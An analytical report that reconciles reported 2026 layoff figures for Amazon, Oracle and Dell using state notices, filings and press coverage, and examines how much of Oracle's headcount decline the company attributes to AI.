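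Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described the 16,000 jobs as corporate jobs worldwide, though Galetti did not call them corporate or name the business units involved. Mullick (2026), in *Major layoffs of 2026*, later listed Amazon Web Services, the Alexa voice assistant, Prime Video, devices and advertising among the divisions affected. Amazon cut about 2,200 of the jobs in Washington, its home state. The state notice lists every job title, and software developers were the largest group, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington*.

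Galetti also wrote that some employees might ask whether Amazon would now announce broad reductions every few months, and answered, "That's not our plan." But she added that every team would keep reviewing its work and make adjustments, so her answer applied only to large, company-wide rounds.

She presented the January cuts as the rest of the October reorganisation, which some teams had not yet finished. The totals support her account, because the 14,000 cuts in October and 16,000 in January add up to the 30,000 that Reuters had reported in October. Amazon probably planned much of the January round in 2025, although the tracker counts all of it in 2026.

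The two figures may not measure the same thing. In October, according to California Insider, Galetti wrote that Amazon would cut jobs in some areas and hire in others, for "an overall reduction in our corporate workforce of approximately 14,000 roles". Read literally, that is a net figure, so more than 14,000 people would have lost their jobs. In January she gave the number of roles affected and mentioned continued hiring separately, which makes the 16,000 a gross figure. If she chose her words carefully, the usual total of 30,000 understates the number of jobs Amazon planned to cut.

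### From 16,000 to 17,267

The tracker's September figure for Amazon was 1,267 higher than the number of job cuts the company announced in January. The Free Press Journal printed the figure without a breakdown, so readers have to reconstruct it from the smaller cuts that became public between February and August.

*Amazon Layoffs*, a list on the independent website LayoffCheck, includes two of the cuts: the closure of a site in Lancaster, New York, and a round of layoffs in the unit that designs robots and other warehouse automation. Amazon also filed notices for two warehouses in Florida.

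| Date | Cut | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | site in Lancaster, New York | 542 |
| March 4 | robotics unit | at least 100 |
| April 17 | warehouse in Homestead, Florida | 616 |
| July 15 | warehouse in Port St. Lucie, Florida | 494 |

All four come to at least 1,752, which is too many. Robotics and the two Florida warehouses come to 1,210, which is 57 too few. Robotics, Homestead and Lancaster come to 1,258, which is 9 too few. Since the robotics figure is a minimum, either combination could match exactly, and it's impossible to tell from the arithmetic which one Lee used.

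Free Press Journal's *How Many Employees Has Amazon Laid Off This Year?* (2026), published in late October, also mentioned an earlier round of fewer than 1,000 job cuts, for which Amazon had given no number. RYT9's *Amazon เดินหน้าปลดพนักงานออฟฟิศในหลายแผนก สวนทางงานใหญ่ AWS สุดอลังการ* (2026), a Thai report based on Reuters, described small cuts through the year in retail, devices and the unit working on artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most of what people can do. The tracker's figure of 17,267 may include some of these cuts. Journalists' estimates are usually round numbers, so the figure probably includes at least one exact count. Warehouse closures are a likely source because the notices include exact numbers.

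CRN identified the 2,200 jobs in Washington as part of the 16,000, so they do not explain the difference. Mullick listed them as a separate cut in February, but adding them would bring Amazon's total to at least 18,200, well above the tracker's figure, so Lee evidently did not count them separately either. Mullick noted that 401 of the jobs were tied to facility closures, so the Washington notice may cover more than corporate staff.

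A much larger group of jobs seems to be missing from the tracker. OPB's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026) reported that, the day before the January announcement, Amazon said it would close all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh grocery stores. LayoffCheck lists notices from January 27 and 28 for 24 permanent closures, 22 in California and two in New York, covering 3,970 jobs. The dates and the size of the sites, none with more than 215 jobs, suggest that nearly all were grocery stores. The tracker's figure can include at most 1,267 of those jobs, unless Lee counted them as part of the 16,000.

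Adding all 3,970 to the 17,267 would give about 21,200, slightly more than Oracle's 21,000. The number of store jobs was probably higher, since the list of notices covers only two states, although some of the workers may have moved to other jobs at Amazon. Oracle's first place in September therefore depended partly on how store workers were counted. They could reasonably be left out of a count of technology layoffs, but so could warehouse workers, and Lee probably included some of those.

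The Free Press Journal's article from late October gives a total of about 17,250 job cuts for Amazon in 2026, which the newspaper reached by adding about 1,250 cuts reported in October to the January round. This does not confirm the tracker's similar figure of 17,267, which appeared before the October cuts. The newspaper left out the robotics and warehouse jobs, and called its total a minimum because Amazon does not publish a total.

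### The Florida warehouses

Amazon announced the Homestead closure on March 5, when about 1,000 people worked there, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon closing its warehouse hub in Homestead for a refit* (2026). Its April 17 notice to the state covered 616 employees, including warehouse workers, transport workers and operations managers. Their jobs would end on July 2 or September 30. These logistics job cuts were unrelated to the removal of corporate management layers that Galetti described.

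Amazon called the closure temporary. A spokesperson told Supply Chain Dive that the company would spend $200 million converting the building into a fulfilment centre, which stores goods and ships them directly to customers. Amazon expected to reopen it in mid-to-late 2028 with more than 1,000 employees. However, the company wrote in its notice to the state that "employee separations resulting from this action are expected to be permanent", and WLRN's *Hundreds of South Florida Amazon workers will be laid off* (2026) reported that Amazon had not promised any of the workers their jobs back.

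WLRN also reported that more than 300 Homestead workers had accepted transfers to other Amazon sites. If they accepted before Amazon filed the notice, the transfers would explain most of the gap between the 1,000 people at the site and the 616 in the notice, and all 616 might still have been laid off. If they were among the 616, only about half of the people in the notice would have been laid off.

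Amazon plans a similar conversion in Port St. Lucie, where its July 15 notice covered 494 employees. The rule on transfers is clearer there, as Retail Dive reported that employees who accept another Amazon job before their leaving date will not be laid off. The warehouse was due to stop operating on September 17, so if the September 2 ranking counted these jobs, it included people who were still working and could still avoid a layoff.

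### Cuts from October to December 2026

Amazon confirmed three more rounds of corporate job cuts after the September ranking but did not publish a total for any of them. The first, on October 6 and 7, affected hundreds of employees in the retail business and came during one of the company's big sales events. The affected teams included customer service, support for independent sellers, and retail engineering, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*. The Free Press Journal mentioned reports of about 1,000 job cuts.

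The second round came at the end of the month, in the devices and services unit. *Amazon reportedly cutting hundreds more jobs* (Miller, 2026) put the number of jobs cut in the hundreds, and the Free Press Journal put it at about 250.

The third was on December 1, during Amazon Web Services' annual conference in Las Vegas. It affected teams working on books, Kindle e-readers, sales to businesses, and human resources, the department that Galetti runs. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) and Reuters both put the number of jobs cut below 1,000. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported a few hundred, according to *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (EconoTimes, 2026).

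| Round | Part of the company | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| early October | retail | hundreds, or about 1,000 |
| late October | devices and services | about 250 |
| December 1 | books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources | a few hundred, fewer than 1,000 |

The three rounds total at most about 2,250 jobs. Adding them to the tracker's September figure would bring Amazon to at most about 19,500, still behind Oracle even excluding Oracle's September cuts.

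Amazon has so far kept to the wording of Galetti's January message, since none of these rounds was broad. Several small rounds in a year can still add up, and they are less well documented than one large round. Amazon published a number for the January cuts, but figures for the later ones come from unnamed sources and journalists' estimates.

### Share of Amazon's workforce

Amazon had roughly 350,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and about 1.56 million employees in all, according to California Insider. The two large rounds of cuts total 30,000 jobs, or about 9% of the corporate workforce and 1.9% of all employees.

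| Cut | Jobs | Share of corporate employees | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14,000 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| January 2026 | 16,000 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Both rounds | 30,000 | 8.6% | 1.9% |

Many reports, including Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon to Eliminate 16,000 More Jobs as AI Drives Shift* (2026), rounded the share of corporate jobs cut up to 10%, which would be exact if Amazon had 300,000 corporate employees. The percentage covers both rounds of cuts, and the January round alone was about half as large.

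The share of corporate jobs cut is the better measure of what happened in Amazon's offices, while the share of all jobs cut is the better measure of the company as an employer. By both measures, Amazon's 2026 cuts were smaller than the falls in headcount at Oracle (13%) and Dell (10%). A ranking by number of jobs cut makes companies with small workforces look better. Amazon's workforce is about ten times the size of Oracle's, so a 13% fall at Amazon would have meant losing about 200,000 jobs.

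### What the announced number leaves open

The January message is good evidence of how many jobs Amazon planned to cut and when it told employees, since it came from the company, which had little reason to exaggerate. It does not show how many people left, because some of the 16,000 could use the 90 days to find another job at Amazon, and the company has not published how many did.

Internal moves could lower the figure considerably. If one in ten of the affected employees found another job at Amazon, the January round would have ended in 14,400 departures. The share was much higher at Homestead, where about a third of the people at the site accepted transfers. But warehouse workers can often do the same job at another site nearby, while office workers in January were looking for jobs at Amazon as it cut office staff in many divisions at once.

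Amazon would drop from second place only if more than 6,200 of the 16,000, or 39%, had stayed at the company, which would put its total below Dell's 11,000. Dell's figure includes people who resigned, so the share would have to be even higher in a comparison of layoffs alone.

The announcement also does not show how much smaller Amazon became, because Galetti wrote that the company would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic. Oracle's and Dell's figures measure the fall in headcount. Amazon's figure on that basis could be far below 17,267, and would also depend on hiring in its warehouses, where most of its employees work.

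## When the jobs were lost

Oracle's headcount fell by 21,000 between June 2025 and May 2026, but the company has not said how many people left each month. Notices to state governments, termination emails and press reports show when three large rounds of layoffs took place. The last round came after May 2026 and is not included in the 21,000.

| Round | Jobs in US notices | Other figures | When the jobs ended |
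|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 814 | more than 3,000 worldwide | October 2025 to early January 2026 |
| March 31, 2026 | 1,778 | "thousands" | mostly June 1 and July 1, 2026 |
| Romania, about June 2026 | none | about 600 | unknown |
| September 14, 2026 | 800 | reports of 3,000 in India | from November 13, 2026 |

### August to October 2025

*Oracle America*, a table of state records from US WARN layoff notices, lists 450 Oracle jobs in notices from mid-August 2025, 355 from September 2 and nine from early October. All were in Seattle or the San Francisco Bay Area, and they ended between October 13 and November 10. Another 65 jobs in Montgomery, Alabama, ended on June 30. In total, 879 US jobs ended in the 2025 part of Oracle's fiscal year.

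The notices miss some layoffs even within the United States. Outlook Business' *Oracle's Global Layoff Drive Continues; Hundreds of Jobs Cut Across US Cities* mentioned social media posts about dismissals in Kansas, Massachusetts and Texas, but gave no numbers for those states.

The best worldwide figure comes from Eurofound, a European Union agency that records large reorganisations. Eurofound's *Oracle* (2025) describes a September 5 plan to cut more than 3,000 jobs, including 404 in Romania and others in the United States, India, the Philippines and Canada. The plan covered the cloud infrastructure division, Oracle Health and corporate staff, with many of the cuts in software development, technical support and consulting. Eurofound attributes the plan to Oracle, but its database draws on the national press as well as company websites, so the 3,000 figure may have come from a journalist's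 estimate.

Eurofound expected the jobs to end between November 3, 2025, and January 3, 2026. Most of the jobs in the September notices ended on November 3, which supports that schedule. Nearly all of the job losses in this round therefore count toward 2025.

### March 31, 2026

There is little evidence for the overall size of the March round. Oracle never announced a total, as Gizmodo pointed out. RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* relayed a CNBC report based on two sources familiar with the matter. *Oracle закладывает дальнейший рост расходов на реструктуризацию* (2026), from the Russian technology publisher Открытые системы, listed the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and Uruguay as the countries affected.

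The US notices are much more precise. In *Oracle cuts over 600 Bay Area jobs in new waves of layoffs*, Avalos (2026) counted 654 jobs in Redwood City, Santa Clara and Pleasanton from Oracle's letters to California. *US WARN layoff notices* lists 1,239 jobs across California, Washington and New York. Layofftracker.us lists 1,289 because its numbers for Washington and New York are higher. Neither total includes Kansas City, Missouri, where Oracle laid off another 539 people.

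In its letter to Missouri, Oracle (2026) gave the number of people in each job. The largest group was 85 software developers, most of them in the lowest three of four grades. The list also includes 42 product managers, 36 systems analysts in the IT department and 21 junior telephone sales representatives. Only a few of the jobs were clinical, including five in managing or maintaining medical terminology, but they show that the cuts reached Oracle Health. That division grew out of Cerner, a medical records company that had its headquarters in the Kansas City area.

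Oracle told the Kansas City employees between March 27 and March 31 that they would lose their jobs, and set their leaving dates between May 26 and June 1. The jobs in the other notices ended on June 1 or July 1, just after the fiscal year ended.

The fall of 21,000 leaves out most of these 1,778 people if Oracle's May 31 headcount included everyone still legally employed, but it includes them if Oracle left out people who had already stopped working. Either way, their job losses count toward calendar 2026.

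The same problem affects a local figure. The number in the headline *Oracle Laid Off 741 Seattle Employees in One Year. It's Blaming AI* (Bramwell, 2026) matches the sum of Oracle's Washington notices in US WARN layoff notices, which list 266 jobs from August to October 2025 and 475 from March 2026. Those 475 jobs, almost two-thirds of the total, ended the day after Oracle's fiscal year closed. Oracle's notice originally listed 491 jobs, according to RTÉ, and the lower number may reflect a later correction.

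The 2025 round gives a rough estimate of the March round's size. If all 814 jobs in the 2025 notices belonged to a round of 3,000, the notices covered 27% of that round. If the August notices were for a separate, earlier wave, only 364 of the 3,000 jobs appeared in notices, or 12%. Applying those shares to the 1,778 jobs in the March notices gives a total of about 7,000 to 15,000 jobs worldwide. The shares could easily have changed between the two rounds, and a missing notice from 2025 would make the estimate too high. Still, the result fits CNBC's "thousands" better than the 30,000 in some press reports that spring.

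### The estimate for Oracle Health

According to The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026), the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that the Oracle Health division had lost 8,000 to 10,000 employees. That would be 38% to 48% of the total fall in headcount. The article also reported that some divisions had lost about 30% of their staff, while cloud infrastructure and AI services teams were largely spared and some had grown.

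There are reasons to doubt the estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 job cuts at Oracle Health. In September, *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day* (Stanciuc, 2026), from the same outlet, reported that TD Cowen's analysts expected the cuts to save $8 billion to $10 billion a year in pay. Both figures could be genuine, but someone may have mistaken billions of dollars for thousands of employees. The Kansas City notice supports the claim that Oracle cut jobs in the division, but not the size of the estimate, because it covers only 539 jobs, about a fifteenth of 8,000, and many of them were not in health care.

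### Romania and India

The only figure for the round in Romania comes from *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (Dayanand, 2026), which reported that Trading Platforms had included around 600 recent job cuts there in its Oracle total of 25,754. Trading Platforms' total was 25,254 on June 26 and 25,754 on July 2, so Oracle probably made the cuts, or the press reported them, around the end of June. The match is imperfect because the total rose by 500 rather than 600, and Trading Platforms' August list went back to the lower number. If the date is right, these jobs are in addition to the 404 that Oracle planned to cut in Romania in 2025, and they are not part of the 21,000.

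The figures for India are less well supported. The Free Press Journal mentioned reports of about 3,000 layoffs there in September 2026 but gave no details of teams or cities. The Jerusalem Post's *Oracle employees received 6 AM email* placed the same round in the United States. A round of 3,000 in India is plausible because Oracle has many employees there and had cut jobs there before, but it remains a rumour without a notice, a company statement or a named source.

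A larger figure for earlier cuts in India looks like a mistake. Kanchwala wrote in *Oracle Has Begun Another Round Of Layoffs* that Oracle had already eliminated around 12,000 jobs in the country. But Oracle's headcount outside the United States fell by 12,000 in fiscal 2026. If India had accounted for all of that, headcount in the other foreign countries would not have fallen overall, despite layoffs in Romania, Canada, the Philippines, Mexico and Uruguay. Hiring could have offset those layoffs, but it is more likely that someone applied the total for all foreign countries to India.

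### September 14, 2026

Business Insider reported the September round in August, a month in advance, citing people familiar with the plans and an internal document. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs*, Oracle wanted to lower its payroll before September 1, the start of its second fiscal quarter, and some teams were to lose more than a tenth of their staff. The layoffs began two weeks after that date, so either the sources had the timing wrong or Oracle changed its schedule.

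Business Insider spoke to three of the employees laid off at the start of the round and saw a copy of the email they received, according to Stanciuc. The email said Oracle had eliminated their role "as part of a broader organizational change". Employees lost access to company systems before they received it, and Oracle offered them four weeks' base pay plus one week for each year of service, Business Standard reported. Открытые системы noted that the March 31 emails had used similar wording.

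Notices in Washington state and California cover 800 of the jobs. The 359 people in Washington worked at Oracle's Seattle offices or from home, and included software engineers, programme managers and directors of user-experience design, according to KIRO 7's *Oracle laying off more than 350 employees in Seattle* (2026). Oracle said in the notice that the offices would stay open and that it was not moving the work elsewhere or contracting it out. Schlosser (2026) wrote in *Oracle cuts 359 Washington jobs in latest AI-driven layoffs* that the cuts fell heavily on engineering and management.

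For the rest of the company, the fullest account comes from LinkedIn. *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026) describes dozens of posts by people who identified themselves as former Oracle employees. They had worked in engineering, technical support and customer success, which means helping clients use software they have bought. Some came from Cerner and from NetSuite, Oracle's business software for smaller companies. One customer success executive had spent about 26 years at Oracle and, before that, at a company it acquired.

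Some of the former employees Millward described had worked on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, including one who managed repairs of the graphics processors used for AI in Oracle's data centres. The September round therefore reached a part of the company that had largely escaped the earlier cuts, although Hale reported that Oracle was still hiring for data-centre jobs. LinkedIn posts help show which teams lost people, but not how many, because some people don't post about losing a job and posting habits differ between professions and countries.

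If the US notices covered the same share of layoffs in this round as in 2025, Oracle laid off between about 3,000 and 6,600 people worldwide in September. All of those cuts fall in 2026, whether one counts from the email or from when the jobs formally end, on or after November 13.

### When Amazon's employees left

Amazon's January and Florida warehouse cuts both fall in 2026, and their dates are easier to establish. Most US employees in the January round had 90 days to find another job at the company, and that period ended around April 28. The Florida cuts fall between July and the end of September, according to state notices.

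The 14,000 corporate cuts that Amazon announced in October 2025 are harder to assign to a year. If those employees also had 90 days to search for another job, that period ended on January 26, 2026. A tracker that goes by the announcement date counts them in 2025, while one that goes by the date people left would count many of them in 2026.

### Moving the cuts to the right year

On September 2, the Layoffs.fyi total for 2026 was 123,305, only 699 more than the 122,606 for all of 2025. Dell's entry of 11,000 covers a fiscal year that ran from February 1, 2025, to January 30, 2026. Without it, the 2026 total is 112,305, and 2026 had not yet passed 2025, as was reported. If people left Dell at an even rate, about 900 of the 11,000 left in January 2026, far too few to bring the 2026 total back above that of 2025.

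Oracle's entry has the same defect, because it reaches back to June 2025. The 879 US jobs that ended between then and December are by themselves more than the whole lead of 699. Removing only the jobs that clearly ended in 2025 gives these totals:

| Jobs removed from the 2026 count | 2026 total on September 2 | Difference from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 123,305 | +699 |
| Oracle's 879 US jobs that ended in 2025 | 122,426 | −180 |
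| Oracle's round of about 3,000 in autumn 2025 | 120,305 | −2,301 |
| Dell's 11,000 | 112,305 | −10,301 |
| Dell's 11,000 and Oracle's 3,000 | 109,305 | −13,301 |

The table does not adjust the 2025 total, which is correct only if that total already included the cuts. It probably included Oracle's, because Roger Lee accepts press reports and the autumn 2025 round had press coverage and numbers in state notices. If Lee entered that round at the time, the tracker counted those people twice, in 2025 and again in the 21,000. Oracle's inclusion is an inference from Lee's rules, because the total of 122,606 does not show which companies it includes.

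If the 2025 list has a Dell entry, it is probably a different error. In March 2025, Dell disclosed that its headcount had fallen by 12,000 over the previous fiscal year, which ran mostly through 2024. If Lee treated that filing like the following year's, the 2025 list includes 12,000 jobs that were mostly lost in 2024. These are different people from the 11,000, so nobody is counted twice, but both entries are in the wrong year. Moving both, and assuming that people left at an even rate, gives about 121,700 for 2025 and 113,200 for 2026, so the 2026 total on September 2 is still lower than the 2025 total.

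If the tracker counted every job in the year it ended, up to 14,000 of Amazon's October 2025 cuts would move from 2025 to 2026, enough to put 2026 back ahead. But the tracker would have to make the same change for every company, and the leaving dates at most of them aren't public. Counting layoffs when employers tell their staff is simpler. On that basis, Amazon's October cuts stay in 2025, most of Dell's departures belong there too, and 2026 had probably not overtaken 2025 by September 2.

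The tracker's count may have reached the 2025 total since then. With Dell's entry removed, it was 10,301 cuts short on September 2. Oracle's September notices account for 800 of those, and NDTV Profit counted more than 5,000 technology job cuts in October. The remaining 4,500 or so would have to come from the rest of September and from November, when US employers' plans for job cuts rose sharply and technology was among the industries most affected.

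### Jobs that can be placed in 2026

For Oracle, the firm minimum is the 2,578 US jobs in the March and September notices. This matches the earlier count of US notices up to mid-September, so that count probably included no notice twice. The low end of Oracle's range in the table below, about 10,000, is the sum of the lower worldwide estimates for those two rounds and the 600 jobs in Romania. The high end, about 27,000, assumes that Oracle lost only 3,000 of the 21,000 jobs in 2025, all in the autumn round, which leaves 18,000 for January to May 2026. It adds the 1,778 jobs in the March notices, in case Oracle still counted those people in May, the 600 in Romania and the higher estimate for September. The high end includes people who resigned, and it could be too low if Oracle's headcount grew in late 2025 apart from the layoffs.

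Amazon's minimum is 17,652 job cuts, the sum of the 16,000 it announced in January and 1,652 at three sites in New York and Florida. Layoffs in its robotics unit and the corporate rounds since October could bring the total to about 20,000. Closing its grocery stores would add nearly 4,000 more. All of these numbers would be lower if they excluded employees who found other jobs at Amazon.

Dell has not published how many people it laid off in 2026, but a rough maximum can be estimated from its severance costs. It paid $569 million in severance in fiscal 2026, or about $52,000 per person if all 11,000 departures were layoffs. At that rate, the $227 million charge in the quarter to May 1, 2026, would cover about 4,400 people. If some of the 11,000 resigned, the cost per layoff would be higher and the charge would cover fewer people. Adding the 900 or so who may have left in January brings the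 maximum to about 5,300.

For calendar 2026, Dell has no clear claim to third place, and Amazon may have cut more jobs than Oracle.

| Company | September 2 ranking | 2026 jobs in notices or company announcements | Estimated range for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about 21,000 | 2,578 | about 10,000 to 27,000 |
| Amazon | 17,267 | 17,652 | about 17,700 to 20,000, or up to 24,000 with grocery stores |
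| Dell | 11,000 | none | up to about 5,300 by early May, later months unknown |

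## What the companies said about AI

Oracle, Amazon and Dell have all given reasons for their job cuts in filings, messages to staff and remarks to investors. Oracle has gone furthest in crediting AI, and most of the headlines that link AI to the loss of 21,000 jobs are based on one sentence in its annual report.

### Oracle's 2026 annual report

Oracle says in its June 2026 10-K that adopting and deploying AI technologies across its operations "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". The statement appears in the risk factors, under a warning that Oracle's periodic restructurings "can be disruptive". Oracle also says there that it has a restructuring plan in place and adjusts its workforce in response to management changes, product changes, performance issues, changes in strategy, acquisitions and other considerations.

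A year earlier, Oracle gave the same list of reasons in the same risk factor but did not mention AI. In 2025 it also warned that restructurings could temporarily reduce productivity while employees adjusted, but in 2026 it dropped the word "temporarily". It also added a warning to the next risk factor, on hiring, that AI tools may require new skills and that Oracle may not manage to retrain its current employees. Oracle evidently rewrote these pages for 2026, so it added the AI sentence deliberately.

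The words "have resulted" mean that, by Oracle's account, AI had already eliminated some jobs. Because the sentence is about Oracle's own use of AI, it supports the explanation that software took over tasks, not the rival explanation that Oracle cut staff to pay for data centres. Oracle doesn't give the number of jobs, the period or the types of work, and "reductions" could mean layoffs or vacancies that it chose not to fill.

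The threat of lawsuits also affects the tense of a risk factor, because shareholders can sue a company for describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2023, for example, a US appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over a filing that described misuse of users' data as a possibility, although the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. Lawyers therefore like to cover the past and the future together. Oracle does this again in the next paragraph of its filing, which says that restructurings "have resulted, and may in the future result" in higher costs and lower productivity.

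The threat of a lawsuit does less to prevent exaggeration, because shareholders are unlikely to sue Oracle for slightly overstating AI's role in job cuts. Still, Oracle would have had little reason to add the sentence if AI had affected only a handful of jobs. The risk factor is good evidence that AI reduced Oracle's workforce by more than a trivial amount, but it gives almost no indication of the size of the reduction.

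A note to the accounts in the same 10-K is stronger evidence of intent, because it describes a plan that Oracle's management approved rather than a risk to investors. The 2026 restructuring plan is meant to carry out "certain strategic measures" and improve efficiency, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". Oracle describes its previous plan, from fiscal 2024, as a response to acquisitions and other operational activities, without mentioning AI.

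The note describes AI as one part of a plan expected to cost up to $2.1 billion. Oracle doesn't identify the "certain functions", and it breaks down the cost by line of business rather than by reason, so these figures can't show what share of the severance went to people whose work AI had taken over.

### How the press read the filing

Headlines about the filing on June 23 varied in how much they attributed to AI. The Next Web's headline said the filing "explicitly blames AI", and its article called the sentence the most candid admission yet that AI was replacing jobs at scale. *Oracle sheds 21,000 jobs in a year as AI rewrites the payroll* (Ingham, 2026) likewise reported that Oracle blamed AI for the whole decline. *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (Moon, 2026) was closer to the text and called AI "one of the reasons", though its headline treated a net fall in headcount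 as layoffs. TechSpot (2026) used "admits" in its headline, but its article listed the filing's other reasons and added one of its own, a shortage of cash.

Oracle reported that its headcount had fallen by 21,000 and, in another part of the filing, that AI had caused some reductions. It did not attribute the whole decline to AI. Some headlines combined the two statements and attributed 21,000 job cuts to AI, but that figure includes people who resigned. Those headlines also left out the five other reasons Oracle gives in the paragraph that mentions AI.

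The Next Web argued that the sentence in Oracle's 10-K carries extra weight because the company's lawyers were comfortable making the claim to regulators. That is fair for the claim that AI has reduced the workforce, since a false statement in a 10-K can be costly. But the sentence contained no number, so the lawyers' approval doesn't support the one journalists added.

### What Oracle told investors and employees

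Oracle had been more specific about AI in its quarterly results release of March 10, three months before the annual report. Oracle (2026) wrote that AI models had become so efficient at generating code that it was reorganising its product development teams into smaller groups. It added that the technology let it "build more software in less time with fewer people". On March 31, Oracle began its largest known round of layoffs of the year.

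Unlike the risk factor, this claim includes an explanation of how AI could reduce jobs. If AI tools let five developers do the work of ten, Oracle can build twice as much software or employ fewer developers, and it told investors it was doing some of both. Smaller teams don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because 100 developers can move from ten teams of ten to 20 teams of five. But the phrase "fewer people" is harder to reconcile with an unchanged headcount, and Oracle's research and development headcount fell by about 7,000 over the fiscal year.

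Even if the AI coding tools cited in the release explained the entire decline in research and development, they would account for only a third of the 21,000 jobs lost. Oracle did not mention sales and marketing, where headcount fell by the largest percentage of any big function. Another kind of AI tool may have replaced salespeople, but Oracle has not specifically said so.

Mike Sicilia, one of Oracle's two chief executives, repeated the point to financial analysts, crediting AI coding tools with "enabling smaller engineering teams to deliver more complete solutions", according to Computer Weekly's *What’s driving Oracle’s latest job cuts?* The trade publication CIO Dive reports that Oracle's example was three customer-experience applications that small teams had built, including one it used to launch its own new website. The applications are a real result, but a small sample of the output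 of a company with more than 40,000 people in research and development.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer, went further at a company conference in the spring, saying that AI models, rather than Oracle's programmers, were writing its code. Some of the people Oracle laid off described the tools less favourably. One former software manager said that junior engineers used AI to produce a lot of faulty code that senior engineers then had to repair. A technical writer said the tools saved her team no time, but that Oracle had asked the team to document its work so it could train AI systems on it. If her account is right, Oracle meant to automate some of this work whether or not the tools were ready. Both Ellison and the former employees have reasons to give a slanted account.

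JP Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Computer Weekly that AI replaces employees only when a proven system does their work "the day after the layoffs", which he called rare even at big technology firms. He thought financial pressure was the likelier reason for Oracle's cuts. Gownder's test suits jobs that software takes over entirely, but it is too strict for the change Oracle described in March, because a coding tool that makes developers faster can reduce the number a company needs even if it can't do any one developer's job.

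Oracle may also have cut jobs because it expected AI to do the work later, an explanation that falls between the other two. Before the March layoffs, Ford (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch*, that Oracle was planning cuts to manage its cash flow and that they would target roles it expected to need less because of AI. On that account, a shortage of cash made Oracle cut jobs, and forecasts about AI influenced which ones. Such cuts would fail Gownder's test and fit poorly with the wording of the 10-K, in which Oracle attributes past reductions to AI it had already adopted.

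The day after the March release, Oracle raised the expected cost of its restructuring plan from about $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth*. Progress in AI coding may have led management to enlarge the plan. But about three-quarters of the final budget was already in place, so the release came late in a reorganisation that had begun months earlier.

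Oracle gave the employees it dismissed a different reason. In the March 31 email, it cited "Oracle's current business needs" and "a broader organisational change", according to City AM's *Oracle chops headcount as AI reshapes Big Tech workforce*. The September email used much the same language.

| Date in 2026 | Audience | Reason Oracle gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | investors, in a results release | AI code generation allows smaller product teams |
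| March 31 | dismissed employees, by email | current business needs and organisational change |
| June | investors, in the 10-K | management, products, performance, strategy and acquisitions, and also the adoption of AI |
| September 14 | dismissed employees, by email | organisational change |

Oracle also told the BBC, in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI*, that as its cloud and AI businesses grew, it would "continually balance our resources and restructure our development group" to have the right people in place. The statement refers to AI as something Oracle sells. It singles out the development group, as the March release did, but doesn't attribute the restructuring to coding tools.

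These accounts are compatible, since "organisational change" could include almost anything. But Oracle told investors, who tend to welcome higher productivity, that AI was a cause of job losses, and didn't mention AI in the reason it gave the employees it was laying off. A company under financial pressure would also rather tell shareholders that it needs fewer developers than that it needs the money. These incentives are a reason to discount the March release somewhat, but not to dismiss it, because Oracle did reduce its development staff.

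### The story of the 47 database administrators

The most vivid story of AI replacing people at Oracle is about a team of 47 database administrators in Austin, Texas. Database administrators keep databases running by installing updates, checking backups and fixing whatever slows the system down. In the story, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) took over the team's work, and three senior architects now oversee the agents.

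The Next Web told the story in June as an example of Oracle replacing whole teams. It credited a report in Time and said it could not verify the example from Oracle's own disclosures. A Time report on the March 31 layoffs can't be the origin, because investingLive (2026), a financial news site, had published the same details on March 12. Its article attributes the story to a single unnamed source, so the example can't be traced further.

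investingLive's article adds some context. Oracle had supposedly spent about eight months testing AI agents in its cloud division, and internal figures suggested that the agents could detect and deal with about 94% of database problems before a person had to step in. Going from 47 people to three is also a cut of 94%. That may be a coincidence, but one figure could equally be a garbled version of the other.

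Several other claims in the article have not held up:

- It describes cuts of 20,000 to 30,000 jobs as publicly confirmed. The Next Web (2026) reported on March 31 that Oracle had confirmed no total, and that the range was an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen.
- It warns that cuts could reach 45,000. Oracle's headcount fell by 21,000 over the whole fiscal year.
- It reports severance of up to 18 months' salary for some employees, with early vesting of their shares. Oracle's offer was four weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, so 18 months' pay would have required 74 years at the company. Some of those it laid off in March also lost large amounts of unvested shares.

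The story about the Austin team could still be true. Routine database maintenance is the kind of work that software can automate, and Oracle sells software for that purpose. Oracle's known state layoff notices for March cover California, Washington, New York and Missouri. Texas is not among them, but a cut of 44 jobs there could have been too small to require a notice.

No one from the team or from Oracle has confirmed the example, so it remains a rumour despite its precise numbers. Even if every detail is right, 44 jobs are 0.2% of the 21,000, so the example would show that AI could replace almost an entire team at Oracle, but not that it did so often.

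### Amazon: a forecast about AI, then cuts for other reasons

In a memo to employees on June 17, 2025, before Amazon announced its large cuts, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that he expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. He said Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of work.

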